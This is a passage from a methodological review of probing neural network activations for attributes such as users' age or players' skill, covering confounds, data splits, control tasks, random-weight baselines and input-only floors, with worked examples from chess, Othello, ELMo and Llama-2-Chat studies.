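Differences between people can also make an attribute harder to detect. In some of the datasets, each person provided recordings under both labels, for example at rest and while doing arithmetic. When Lin and colleagues removed the directions in the activations that distinguish people, probe scores for the label rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. A low probe score may therefore mean that these differences are masking the attribute.

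Shared material causes a similar problem. If every participant watches the same videos, a probe can identify the video from a new person's data and predict the label from that. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) tests for this by sorting the videos into arbitrary categories, each with one video for every emotion, so that identifying the emotion does not reveal the category. If a probe can still predict the category for new people, it must be identifying videos. The remedy is to hold out items as well as people. For example, when Sun and colleagues probed for the type of algorithm in a program, they kept all solutions to the same problem on one side of the split.

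### Students' programming habits

*Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) studies people who differ in both what they worked on and when. The data come from Pencil Code, a free website for learning to program, and cover 2015 to 2024. Each trace contains the successive versions of a program that a student ran while working on it. The main network is a small language model that receives the student's ID and looks up a vector of 768 numbers for it, called the student embedding. Training adjusts this vector to help predict that student's code, so the embedding summarizes the student's past work. A new student starts with a random embedding. A chess network, by contrast, has to infer a player's skill from the current game.

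In one experiment, Ross and colleagues fitted linear probes to the network's activations for unfinished traces. The probes predicted what the student would do next, such as how many more attempts they would make and whether they would backtrack (move further from their final program). In another, they fitted nonlinear probes to the embeddings of 2,000 students to predict averages for each student, such as the number of comments in their code.

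The study uses two shuffling controls. The first pairs each target with the wrong embedding, so a probe can learn only the overall distribution of the targets. Probes trained on the correct pairings did better on every measure, so the distribution does not fully explain their scores. The second control gives the network the right code but another student's ID. The true ID led to better predictions for most targets, though not for whether the final program would run. The code alone therefore does not account for the whole score on most targets.

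Another comparison used a network trained only on students' final programs. Embeddings from the full traces predicted every property better except the year in which the student worked. These embeddings therefore contain information about how students work as well as what they produce.

These controls do not show which facts about a student the embedding contains. Shuffling breaks every link between the vector and the student, including those to the student's year and choice of assignments. Students from the same year may have had similar assignments, teachers and versions of the website. If these affected how many comments students wrote, a probe could predict the number of comments from the year without detecting a personal habit.

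The embeddings contain the year, because the network generated programs with the right year in their timestamps when given a student's ID. When Ross and colleagues fitted embeddings for new students, predictions of the year improved sharply after a single trace, while results for comments and backtracking were mixed. A stricter test would compare students who worked on the same assignments in the same year.

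The two experiments also differ in how well they guard against identity confounding. Each student has only one embedding, so a random split of the embeddings puts different students in the training and test sets. But the nonlinear probes predicted averages over all of a student's traces, including those that had shaped the embedding, so their success is not evidence that they can forecast later behaviour. For the linear probes, Ross and colleagues report random splits of traces and do not mention keeping each student's traces together. Some of the benefit of the true ID could therefore come from identifying students and predicting their usual behaviour.

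Several people can also share one account. A few accounts with more than 200 traces belonged to whole classes. Ross and colleagues excluded these from the probing experiments, but smaller shared accounts could remain.

### When labels come from different sources

A source is the study, school, website or other place that a record came from. If most of the records with a given label come from one source, a probe can predict the label by recognising the source. Suppose a researcher collects teenagers' messages from a gaming forum and retirees' messages from a gardening forum. A probe for age could score well just by telling the forums apart, and testing it on new people from the same forums would not reveal the problem. Generated conversations, such as the role-played ones that Garg tested, can have the same problem if the generator gives each group its own style.

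Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, measured how large this effect can be. They used mouse skulls, but the structure is the same as in data about people. They pooled 5,814 scans from 23 studies and trained a network to distinguish mice with mutations from controls. On test data with equal numbers of each, accuracy was 87.2%. But 78% of the controls came from four studies that contained no mutants, and a classifier given only the study each skull came from had a balanced accuracy of 87.4%.

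They then looked only at studies that contributed both mutants and controls to the test set. Specificity, the share of controls that the network classified correctly, fell from 0.796 to 0.321. The network misclassified 36 of the 53 controls from these studies as mutants, compared with 7 of the 158 controls from the control-only studies. AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.729, so some signal remained, although this figure still includes comparisons between mutants and controls from different studies.

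The right split depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | What to hold out | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The probe works on later records from known people | Each person's later records | Does not test new people |
| It works on new people from the same sources | Whole people | The probe may detect the source |
| It detects the attribute within a source | Whole people, with a separate score for each source | Requires sources with more than one label |
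| It works on new sources | Whole sources | Impossible for a label that occurs in only one source |

Tabulating the labels by source before probing shows which of these claims the data can support. If every teenager comes from one forum and every retiree from another, no split can separate age from forum, and the researcher needs other data.

Failure on a new source is also ambiguous. Schuler and Schuler note that different mutations can change the skull in different ways, so a real signal in one study might not carry over to another. Teenagers might also reveal their age differently on a gaming forum and in a homework chat. If a probe trained on the forum fails on the chat, it may have learned a real sign of age that appears only on the forum, or it may have learned only features of the forum itself.

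### Choosing the layer and the regularisation

A researcher usually has to choose which layer to probe and how strongly to regularise the probe. Regularising penalises large weights so that the probe fits the training data less closely. If the researcher uses the test people's data to make these choices, the probe's score on that data is no longer a fair estimate of its accuracy on new people. Suppose a network has 16 layers, none of which contains the attribute, and the researcher tests a probe on each with 40 people. If the scores were independent, the best would average about 64%, which is 1.8 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller.

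Nested cross-validation avoids the problem. The researcher sets some people aside for testing, then divides the rest into folds by person and uses these to compare layers and penalties. The researcher then refits the probe with the best combination on everyone outside the test set and scores it once on the test people. This process is repeated with different test people until everyone has been in the test set.

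*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) probed language models for whether a person or an AI had written a text. Each human text stayed on the same side of the split as the AI texts based on it, so the probe could not benefit from recognising the topic. Laubrock chose the penalty by cross-validation within the training groups, and probed every network at the same relative depth, which is simpler than searching for the best layer.

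Karvonen trained the chess probes on 10,000 games, tested them on 10,000 others and reported the most accurate layer. The paper mentions no separate data for choosing that layer, but the test set was large enough to make this a minor issue. Even if only 1,000 test games remained after Karvonen excluded players with middling ratings, picking the best of 16 layers would add less than 2 points to a score near 90%, far less than the 20-point gap between trained and untrained networks.

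The paper also reports holding out games but does not mention holding out players, so some players may have games in both the training and test sets, and a probe could learn to detect their favourite openings. Splitting the data by player would rule this out, though the effect is probably small here too. If the training games were a random draw from 16 million, a player with 1,000 games in that pool would have, on average, only 0.6 games in the training set.

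### When there are few people

Collecting more records from the same people helps much less than recruiting new ones. A standard formula for the effective number of independent records is

n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of people, m is the number of records from each, and ρ is the correlation between the probe's errors on two records from the same person. With 40 people, 50 records each and ρ = 0.2, the 2,000 records are worth about 185 independent ones. Collecting 500 records from each person would raise this only to 198, but doubling the number of people would raise it to 370.

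Researchers with data from only a few people often test on one person at a time and train on all the others. In a paper by Little and colleagues, Gaël Varoquaux advises against this because such small test sets measure error poorly. He recommends repeated random splits with 10% to 20% of the data in the test set. Testing on one person at a time can also distort the score. With two groups of 20 people, leaving one person out makes that person's group the smaller one in the training data. A probe that finds no signal and always guesses the larger group would be wrong every time and score 0%.

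Repeated splits reuse the same people, so the variation between splits does not measure the full uncertainty. Confidence intervals should come from resampling people, with each person's data kept together. Shuffling labels by person gives a valid test even in small samples, but it cannot make up for too few participants. With three people in each group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the names of the two groups leaves the AUROC unchanged, so at least 2 of the 20 assignments give the same AUROC as the true labels. The p-value cannot be lower than 0.10, however well the probe performs.

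## Choosing a linear or nonlinear probe and checking what it learns by itself

A researcher also has to decide how flexible the probe should be. A flexible probe can find signals that a simple one misses, but it can also learn part of the task itself, which makes its score weaker evidence about the network.

### Three common probes

For a yes-or-no attribute, the usual choice is a logistic probe. From an activation h, it computes the probability that the answer is yes:

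p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Fitting means choosing the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ controls the regularisation.

For a numerical attribute such as a rating, a ridge probe predicts ŷ = w·h + b and minimises

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

Both of these are linear probes. A one-hidden-layer probe first computes a set of intermediate numbers z, called hidden units, and then takes a weighted sum of those:

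z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ŷ = g(w₂·z + b₂)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, the two steps would reduce to a single weighted sum. A linear probe on an activation of 512 numbers has 513 adjustable numbers. A probe with 10 hidden units has 5,141, and one with 1,000 has 514,001.

A linear probe can add up many features, including confounds, but it gives each one a fixed weight. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer, which lets the effect of one feature depend on another. Suppose the conversations have timestamps, and short messages come mostly from younger users in the mornings and from older users in the evenings. Neither message length nor time of day predicts age by itself, so a linear probe gains nothing from them. A nonlinear probe can predict age by combining the two, even if the network never combines them.

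This problem becomes extreme when the probe is flexible enough. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an arbitrary causal model. They recommend using simple probes where possible and being cautious when only a nonlinear probe succeeds. But a linear probe can fail for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned.

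### Othello and the choice of target

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer network to predict legal moves from 20 million random games, each written as a list of the squares played. They then used probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

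Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong for at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on random weights. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held one of the opponent's. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% when the labels were the discs' colours.

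Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when m × t is +1 and white when it is −1. No weighted sum of m and t can reproduce this product. If all four combinations are equally common, the best logistic fit gives both m and t a weight of zero, so it does no better than guessing. Two hidden units are enough to identify the color, because ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one.

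The recoded target also suits the network's task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the player's own. Nanda and colleagues found components of the network that drew only on the current player's earlier moves, or only on the opponent's, so each component switched between Black's and White's moves from turn to turn.

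Garg later fitted both types of probe to the same network and also measured how well a predictor performs if it uses only which player put a disc on each square, without computing any flips.

| Target | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Disc placement, no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The linear probe for colours did worse than disc placement, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks flips. For the recoded target, the linear probe did far better than placement, and adding a hidden layer did not improve the score.

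Garg's nonlinear probe for colours reached only 0.89, whereas Li and colleagues' reached 98.3%. Garg trained on fewer positions, about 4,700 per square, which probably explains much of the gap. With the same data, a linear probe reached 0.99 on the recoded target. A nonlinear probe is therefore a poor substitute for a well-chosen target when data are scarce, as they often are in studies of people.

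An attribute of a person could cause the same problem. Suppose native English and Spanish speakers each chat in both languages, and a network represents whether users are writing in their native language, since this affects the mistakes they make. A user's native language depends on the combination of this feature and the language of the conversation, just as a disc's colour depends on its owner and the turn. A linear probe for native language could score 50% on the pooled data even though the network has the necessary information.

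One remedy is to probe for the relative attribute. Another is to fit separate linear probes to the English and Spanish conversations. Karvonen did the equivalent in chess, using one set of board probes for White's moves and another for Black's. The probe for White's skill could have a similar weakness, because predicting a move depends on the skill of the player making it, and White makes only half the moves. Players usually face opponents of similar strength, which would hide the problem.

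A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong target. Researchers who try several targets should compare them using only the people in the training set, as they would when comparing layers.

### Control tasks and selectivity

If a nonlinear probe does better than a linear one, the researcher needs to know how much it could have learned without help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with random labels. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "adjective" or "plural noun". The control task works as follows:

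1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
2. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, regardless of context.
3. Train the same type of probe on the same activations to predict these tags.
4. Test it on new sentences, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

The result is the probe's selectivity. Since the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang used activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

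| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can also memorise nearly all of the random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations represent grammar. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made memorising harder. Stronger regularisation or less training data could also help. Dropout, a popular method that randomly sets some values to zero during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

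The nonlinear probes also often mistagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined separate signs of a plural and of a name, which a linear probe is less able to do. In the earlier example of message length and time of day, a probe likewise combines features that the network may hold only separately.

Linear probes are not always good enough, however. In finding the word that another word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the closest equivalent of a linear probe. But the nonlinear probe's selectivity was −0.7, meaning it did slightly better on the random task. Hewitt and Liang still accept that a nonlinear probe may be the better choice for such a task, as long as the researcher tunes it for selectivity.

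### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should simply use the most accurate probe they can find. If the goal is to measure how much information the activations hold about an attribute, every probe gives a lower bound:

I(Y; H) ≥ entropy of Y − the probe's average log loss

Entropy is the uncertainty about Y before seeing the activations, and log loss is the penalty that a logistic probe minimises, measured here in bits. A yes-or-no attribute with equal groups has an entropy of 1 bit, so if a probe has a log loss of 0.6 bits, the activations hold at least 0.4 bits of information about the attribute. A better probe with a log loss of 0.5 bits raises that lower bound to 0.5. On this view, restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse.

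Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. Its best possible solution is a lookup table that stores the tag of every word in the training set, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also reply that, despite the mistakes with singular names, the nonlinear probes made fewer errors overall and so were less likely to mislead.

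Pimentel and colleagues accept that their argument also implies that, by the same measure, the activations for a whole sentence hold exactly as much information as the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore show nothing about the network, only something about language. They call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract, but do not offer one.

The right choice therefore depends on the claim. The most accurate predictor available makes sense for testing whether chats reveal users' ages at all. But a researcher who wants to know whether a network represents age in an accessible form has to limit the probe, and selectivity is a rough guide to how much.

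A later study found that accuracy on a control task depends on the network as well as the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained probes to predict random tags from the activations of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, then repeated this after resetting the model's weights to random values. The accuracy of a nonlinear probe fell from 69.6% to 45.7%, and that of a logistic probe from 48.8% to 35.8%.

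Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe is good at memorising or that the activations make words easy to identify. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo layers, probes on the second layer were slightly less accurate on the real tags than probes on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They attribute the difference to first-layer probes being able to identify the word more easily and use it as a clue. Selectivity is easiest to interpret when comparing different probes on the same activations.

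### Random labels for people

Researchers who probe for attributes of people can use Hewitt and Liang's control by assigning a random label to each person instead of each word. Each person keeps the same label in all of their records.

Drawing a new random label for each record would make the control useless. In the earlier example of 40 people with 50 conversations each, suppose a probe recognises people and scores 95% for age under a record-wise split. If every conversation has its own random label, identifying the person doesn't help, so the control score is about 50% and the selectivity looks high, at about 45 points. If each person has a fixed random label, the probe can memorise those labels as well as it memorised the ages, so the control score is also about 95% and the selectivity is about zero.

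The random-label control needs the same people in its training and test sets, because every probe averages 50% on random labels under a person-wise split. Researchers can run the control on a record-wise split of the training people, use the result to choose a less flexible probe, and then test how well that probe predicts the real attribute in new people.

A control task uses the same kind of labels as the shuffling test by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, but uses them to compare probes of different sizes. Researchers can also give random labels to other things that recur in the data, such as students' assignments, much as the study of EEG and emotion did with videos.

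### Networks with random weights

Another control keeps the labels but replaces the network with an untrained one of the same architecture. A probe on its activations can still do much better than chance. Li and colleagues note in their Othello study that this is expected, because even a random network preserves some information about the moves.

We can see why in a simplified version of Karvonen's chess networks, which read games as strings of 32 different characters. An untrained network gives each character a random vector of 512 numbers. It then mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, and with typical starting weights it gives the earlier positions roughly equal importance. The activation therefore contains something close to an average of the vectors for all the characters so far:

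h ≈ Ef

where the columns of E are the 32 character vectors and f lists how often each character has occurred, as a share of the total. With 512 numbers and only 32 unknowns, a linear probe can recover every share. In chess notation, "x" marks a capture, "+" a check and "O" castling. If weak and strong players differ in how often they do these things, a probe can partly tell them apart without the network having learned anything about chess. This could explain why skill probes on Karvonen's untrained networks scored about 70%, though nobody has tested it.

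Karvonen also found that these probes became more accurate in the deeper layers of the untrained networks, and called the pattern peculiar. It may arise because each layer mixes in more of the earlier text, so that an early layer's activation mainly reflects the current character and a later one is closer to a summary of the whole game. Li and colleagues saw the opposite trend in Othello, where the error of their linear probes on an untrained network rose from 26.7% after the first layer to 28.9% after the last. Mixing could explain this too, because a single square's state depends on details that averaging blurs. Probing the plain average of the character vectors would test this idea. If that probe scored as well as one on the deepest untrained layer, mixing would be enough to explain the chess result.

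Until someone settles the question, the safest comparison is between the trained network and the best layer of the untrained one, repeated with several sets of random weights. The baseline also needs a properly fitted probe. Nanda and colleagues report accuracies of only 34% to 37% for linear probes on an untrained Othello network, while always guessing the most likely state for each square and move number scored 61.8% without using the activations. A well-fitted probe should at least match a constant guess for each square, so such a low baseline probably makes the trained network look better than it should.

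A probe can be almost as accurate on an untrained network as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang probed a version of ELMo with random layers on top of its trained word vectors. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on this version, compared with 96.6% on the trained second layer. Selectivity differed much more, at 20.6 for the random version and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests that the probe on the random layers relied more on identifying words.

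The two controls can also disagree. *Probing via Prompting* tested a method in which researchers train a prefix, add it to GPT-2's input, and have GPT-2 output the tag itself. This method's selectivity was 19.8, lower than the nonlinear probe's 24.4 and the logistic probe's 40.8. But it learned the least from the untrained network. Its accuracy on the real tags there was 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the logistic probe reached 38.8%. A method can therefore look worst by one control and best by the other, which is a reason to report both.

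### How much data the probe needs

A probe that finds a clear pattern usually needs fewer examples than one that has to memorise. Voita and Titov (2020) turned this into a score in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, so lower is better.

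In the version that is easiest to use, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block contains t₁ labels and costs t₁ log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, earlier labels)

where the sum runs over all the labels after the first block.

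Suppose two probes for a yes-or-no attribute both end up 80% accurate on a dataset of 1,000 people, and assign their answers a probability of 80%. Encoding each label then takes an average of 0.72 bits, instead of the 1 bit needed without a probe. If the first probe reaches this level after 100 people and the second only after 500, and neither helps before then, encoding all the labels takes about 750 bits with the first probe and 861 with the second. The first probe's total is lower because it learned a pattern that was easier to find, a difference that final accuracy doesn't measure.

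Voita and Titov applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. In ELMo's first layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for the real tags and 91.9% for the random ones, but the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. In the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, with 96.3% against 93.7%, but the real tags still had the shorter description, at 173 kilobits against 302. Description length was also more stable than accuracy across probe sizes.

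For data about people, each block should contain only people who did not appear in earlier blocks. Otherwise the probe could shorten the description by recognising individuals from earlier blocks.

### A confound that the network represents

These checks all test whether the probe learns the task itself or whether a network with random weights would work as well, but they can't identify which property the probe has found. Suppose the network computes the topic of each conversation and stores it in linear form, and the topic agrees with age for 80% of users, as in the earlier example. A linear probe for age can then score 80% by reading the topic. With random labels, the same type of probe scores about 50% on new users. If recognising topics takes training, the probe also does better on the trained network than on an untrained one. The description is also short, because the probe needs few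 examples to find such a clear pattern.

This probe passes every check, but its score reflects the network's representation of the topic, not of age. Telling the two apart requires comparing users of different ages who write about the same topic, for example by shuffling the age labels only within each topic.

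## Measuring what the input gives away without the network

Users' choice of words can reveal a lot about their age, even without a neural network. Before concluding that a network estimates an attribute of the user, a researcher needs to know how well the raw input predicts that attribute. An input-only baseline measures this with a simple predictor trained on features of the input, such as word counts, without access to the network's activations. Garg calls the baseline's score the floor. If a probe scores no higher than the floor, its score is not evidence that the network has computed anything beyond those features.

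### Building the baseline

The features a baseline needs depend on the claim being tested. It needs the topic of the conversation if the claim is that a network infers age from more than topic, and word counts if the claim is that the network uses more than vocabulary. Garg recommends settling the attribute, the baseline's features and the full input before looking at any probe scores. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to stop adding features while the probe still outperforms the baseline.

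The baseline also needs the same labels as the probe and the same people in its training and test sets. Garg fits several kinds of predictor, including linear models, small neural networks and decision trees, picks the best on validation data and scores it once on the test data. A badly fitted baseline would make the probe look better by comparison. For conversations, Garg's features are counts of single words, pairs of neighbouring words and sequences of two to four characters, with less weight on those that occur in many texts.

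These counts contain most of the information in a text, but the baseline can use only what it learns from the probe's training data. Suppose that several older users in the training set mention a pension, and one in the test set mentions an annuity. If "annuity" never appears in the training set, the baseline cannot connect the two words. Both appeared in similar contexts in the network's own training data, so its activations for them may be alike, and a probe can apply what it learned from "pension" to "annuity". A probe can therefore beat the floor because the network has learned what words mean, even if the network has not estimated the user's age. One way to check is to add a baseline that uses sentence embeddings, which are vectors from another network that summarise the meaning of a text.

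### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The ceiling is the best score that any predictor could reach from the full input, and the headroom is the distance between floor and ceiling. Garg's formula gives the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features, and a share of 1 means it does as well as the input permits. The scores can be R² for numerical attributes or accuracy for categorical ones.

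Researchers rarely know the ceiling. When Garg could not estimate it, he set it to 1, which can only lower a positive share. Underestimating the floor raises the share, so the result is approximate. In one of his examples, linear probes predict the dates of historical figures from their names, using activations from Meta's Llama 2 models. The spelling of the names alone gave an R² of 0.60. The probes reached 0.79 on a small version of the model and 0.83 on a large one, so they recovered 46% and 58% of the headroom.

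If no single set of features is clearly right, Garg suggests reporting nested baselines, each containing all the features of the one before. In the invented example below, a probe classifies users as older or younger with 85% accuracy, and the ceiling is set to 100%.

| Features in the baseline | Floor | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Message length and punctuation | 55% | 0.67 |
| The same, plus topic | 70% | 0.50 |
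| The same, plus word and character counts | 80% | 0.25 |

A researcher who published only the top row would give a much more favourable impression of the same probe.

We can learn little about a network from a probe's score when there is almost no headroom, which can happen in two ways. Suppose a researcher probes a chess network for White's chance of winning, which depends on the pieces on the board and the players' skill. If White is a queen ahead, skill hardly matters, and counting the pieces predicts the result almost as well as anything could. This raises the floor towards the ceiling, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity. If the game is only two moves old, skill matters a great deal, but almost nothing about it can be inferred from the moves. This lowers the ceiling towards the floor, which Garg calls weak identification.

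Garg demonstrated the effect with small networks trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. The networks received each study's estimate and its sampling variance, and had to infer how much the true effects differed between studies. The probe's target was the studies' total precision, which depends on this hidden spread. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the target. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 0.78 of the gap between floor and ceiling before the switch and 0.82 after it, so the lower R² was not evidence that the network's representation had become worse. A probe for users' ages could show the same drop if the conversations became shorter.

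The formula does not work when a cue reverses between the training and test data. Garg trained a wording baseline to tell true from false statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements that one number is smaller, where its accuracy was zero. When the floor is this far below chance, comparing the probe directly with chance is better.

### A rough figure for chess skill

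Karvonen did not report an input-only baseline for the chess skill probes, but we can put the untrained network's score in its place. For the 16-layer network, with the ceiling set to 1, this gives

(0.905 − 0.693) / (1 − 0.693) = 0.69

For the 8-layer network, the figure is 0.62.

The untrained network is not a true floor, because nobody chose which features its activations contain. If those features amount to little more than character counts, a simple predictor given the opening moves, number of captures and pieces left might do better than 69.3%. If it reached 80%, the share would fall to about one half. The ceiling is also too high, because no predictor could classify every player correctly from a single game. If the best possible accuracy were 95%, the original share would rise to 0.82.

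Comparing the trained and untrained networks shows how much training contributes to the score, but not how much simple features of the game could have contributed. Measuring that for Karvonen's probe would require nested baselines, for example one using character counts, a second adding the opening moves, and a third adding captures and remaining pieces.

### Conditional probing

Comparing a probe with a floor can underrate a network that has dropped the obvious information but added something new. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose giving the probe the baseline's features as well. They train one probe on the baseline features B alone and another on B and the activation h joined into a single vector. The difference is what the activation adds:

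gain = score(B and h) − score(B)

The ordinary comparison is score(h) − score(B). The two can give different results. In the earlier example, topic matches age group for 80% of users and a separate signal of age is right for 70%, with unrelated errors. If the activations instead contain the signal but nothing about the topic, the ordinary comparison gives 70% − 80%, or −10 percentage points, which suggests that the network adds nothing.

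Conditional probing finds the signal if the researcher uses a suitable score. With equal age groups, uncertainty about a user's age starts at 1 bit. Knowing the topic reduces it to 0.722 bits, and knowing the signal as well reduces it to 0.645, a gain of 0.077 bits. But accuracy stays at 80%, because the best guess still follows the topic. The gain appears only in a measure such as log loss, which takes the probe's confidence into account.

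Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to parts of speech in the language model ELMo, using the model's input-layer word vectors as the baseline. In the ordinary comparison, the first layer after the input provided 0.20 bits more information than the baseline, and the second provided 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers therefore came from losing information that the word itself provides. This partly supports Hewitt and Liang's explanation that first-layer probes could identify words more easily. Hewitt and colleagues also found a similar pattern in RoBERTa, a language model with 12 layers after the input, but conditioning on the word vectors did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

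A conditional gain is hard to interpret without knowing the largest gain possible. In Garg's experiment with noisier studies, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom for linear predictors fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain divided by the headroom was about 0.95 both times, although the drop in gain alone could again have suggested a worse representation.

The method also conditions only on what the researcher puts into B. If B contains only the topic, the gain could still come from spelling, message length or any other confound that B leaves out.

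### Role-played users

The best-known probes for user attributes come from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The dashboard shows users what a chatbot appears to have inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It gets these estimates from linear probes on the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's chatbot Llama-2-Chat.

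Because suitable real conversations were not available, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations between a chatbot and an imaginary user. The prompts specified the user's attribute and asked for a conversation that reflected it. The team appended the start of a chatbot reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the activation at the last token of that text. Probes at the best layers reached accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98 on the 20% of conversations held out.

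Chen and colleagues take the general increase in accuracy with depth as a sign that their probes were not simply picking up the raw text, but we would expect the same increase if they were. The appended words are the same for every user, so an early layer's activation at their position mostly reflects those words. Later layers bring in more of the conversation, including any words that reveal the user's attribute. Karvonen's skill probes also improved with depth on untrained networks with random weights.

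Garg trained a word and character baseline on the same conversations. The table shows its accuracy on the whole collection, on Llama-2-Chat's conversations alone, and on Llama-2-Chat's conversations after training on GPT-3.5's. The released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education.

| Attribute | Largest class | Published probe | Floor (95% interval) | Floor, Llama-2-Chat only | Floor, GPT-3.5 to Llama-2-Chat |
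|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 groups) | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender (2) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Education (3) | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | no data | no data |
| Socioeconomic status (3) | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Every probe score lies within the floor's interval. Floors computed from the user's messages alone were almost the same, from 0.91 to 0.98, so the cues are in what the imaginary users write. The share of the headroom is not much use here because the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, and a difference of one or two points between probe and floor moves the share anywhere from −0.24 to 0.27.

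The education result suggests that some of these cues are artifacts of the dataset rather than signs of the attribute. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 label the users as a check, it could not reliably determine their education unless the conversation stated it, yet word counts identified the education group 97% of the time. GPT-4 had no labelled examples to learn from and confused some of the categories, but we would expect this contrast if the models that wrote the conversations consistently used certain words for each group.

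Garg similarly attributes the lower scores across generators partly to the style of the model that wrote the text. For gender, though, the score is low mainly because Llama-2-Chat's imaginary users revealed their gender less clearly. A baseline trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached only 0.77, so switching from GPT-3.5's conversations lowered the score by one point. Switching lowered the scores for age and socioeconomic status by 5 and 7 points, so most of the wording cues carried over from one generator to the other.

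The conversations were supposed to reveal the attribute, so they leave almost no room for a probe to do better than word counts, whatever the network contains. Garg therefore concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat has an estimate of its users. Training the probes on GPT-3.5's conversations and testing them on Llama-2-Chat's would be more informative. For gender, the floor of 0.76 would leave 24 points of headroom. Chen and colleagues also steered the chatbot's answers by changing its activations, which is separate evidence about whether the network uses the attribute.

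### Probes that beat text baselines

Probes can outperform classifiers that use only the input text, even across generators. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* (2026) used 903 artificial requests for help with high-stakes decisions. Each request mentioned demographic information, either as an administrative detail or in a way that subtly made it relevant to the decision. On text from a different generator, the probes distinguished the two kinds of request with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for word counts and about 0.72 for the best sentence embeddings.

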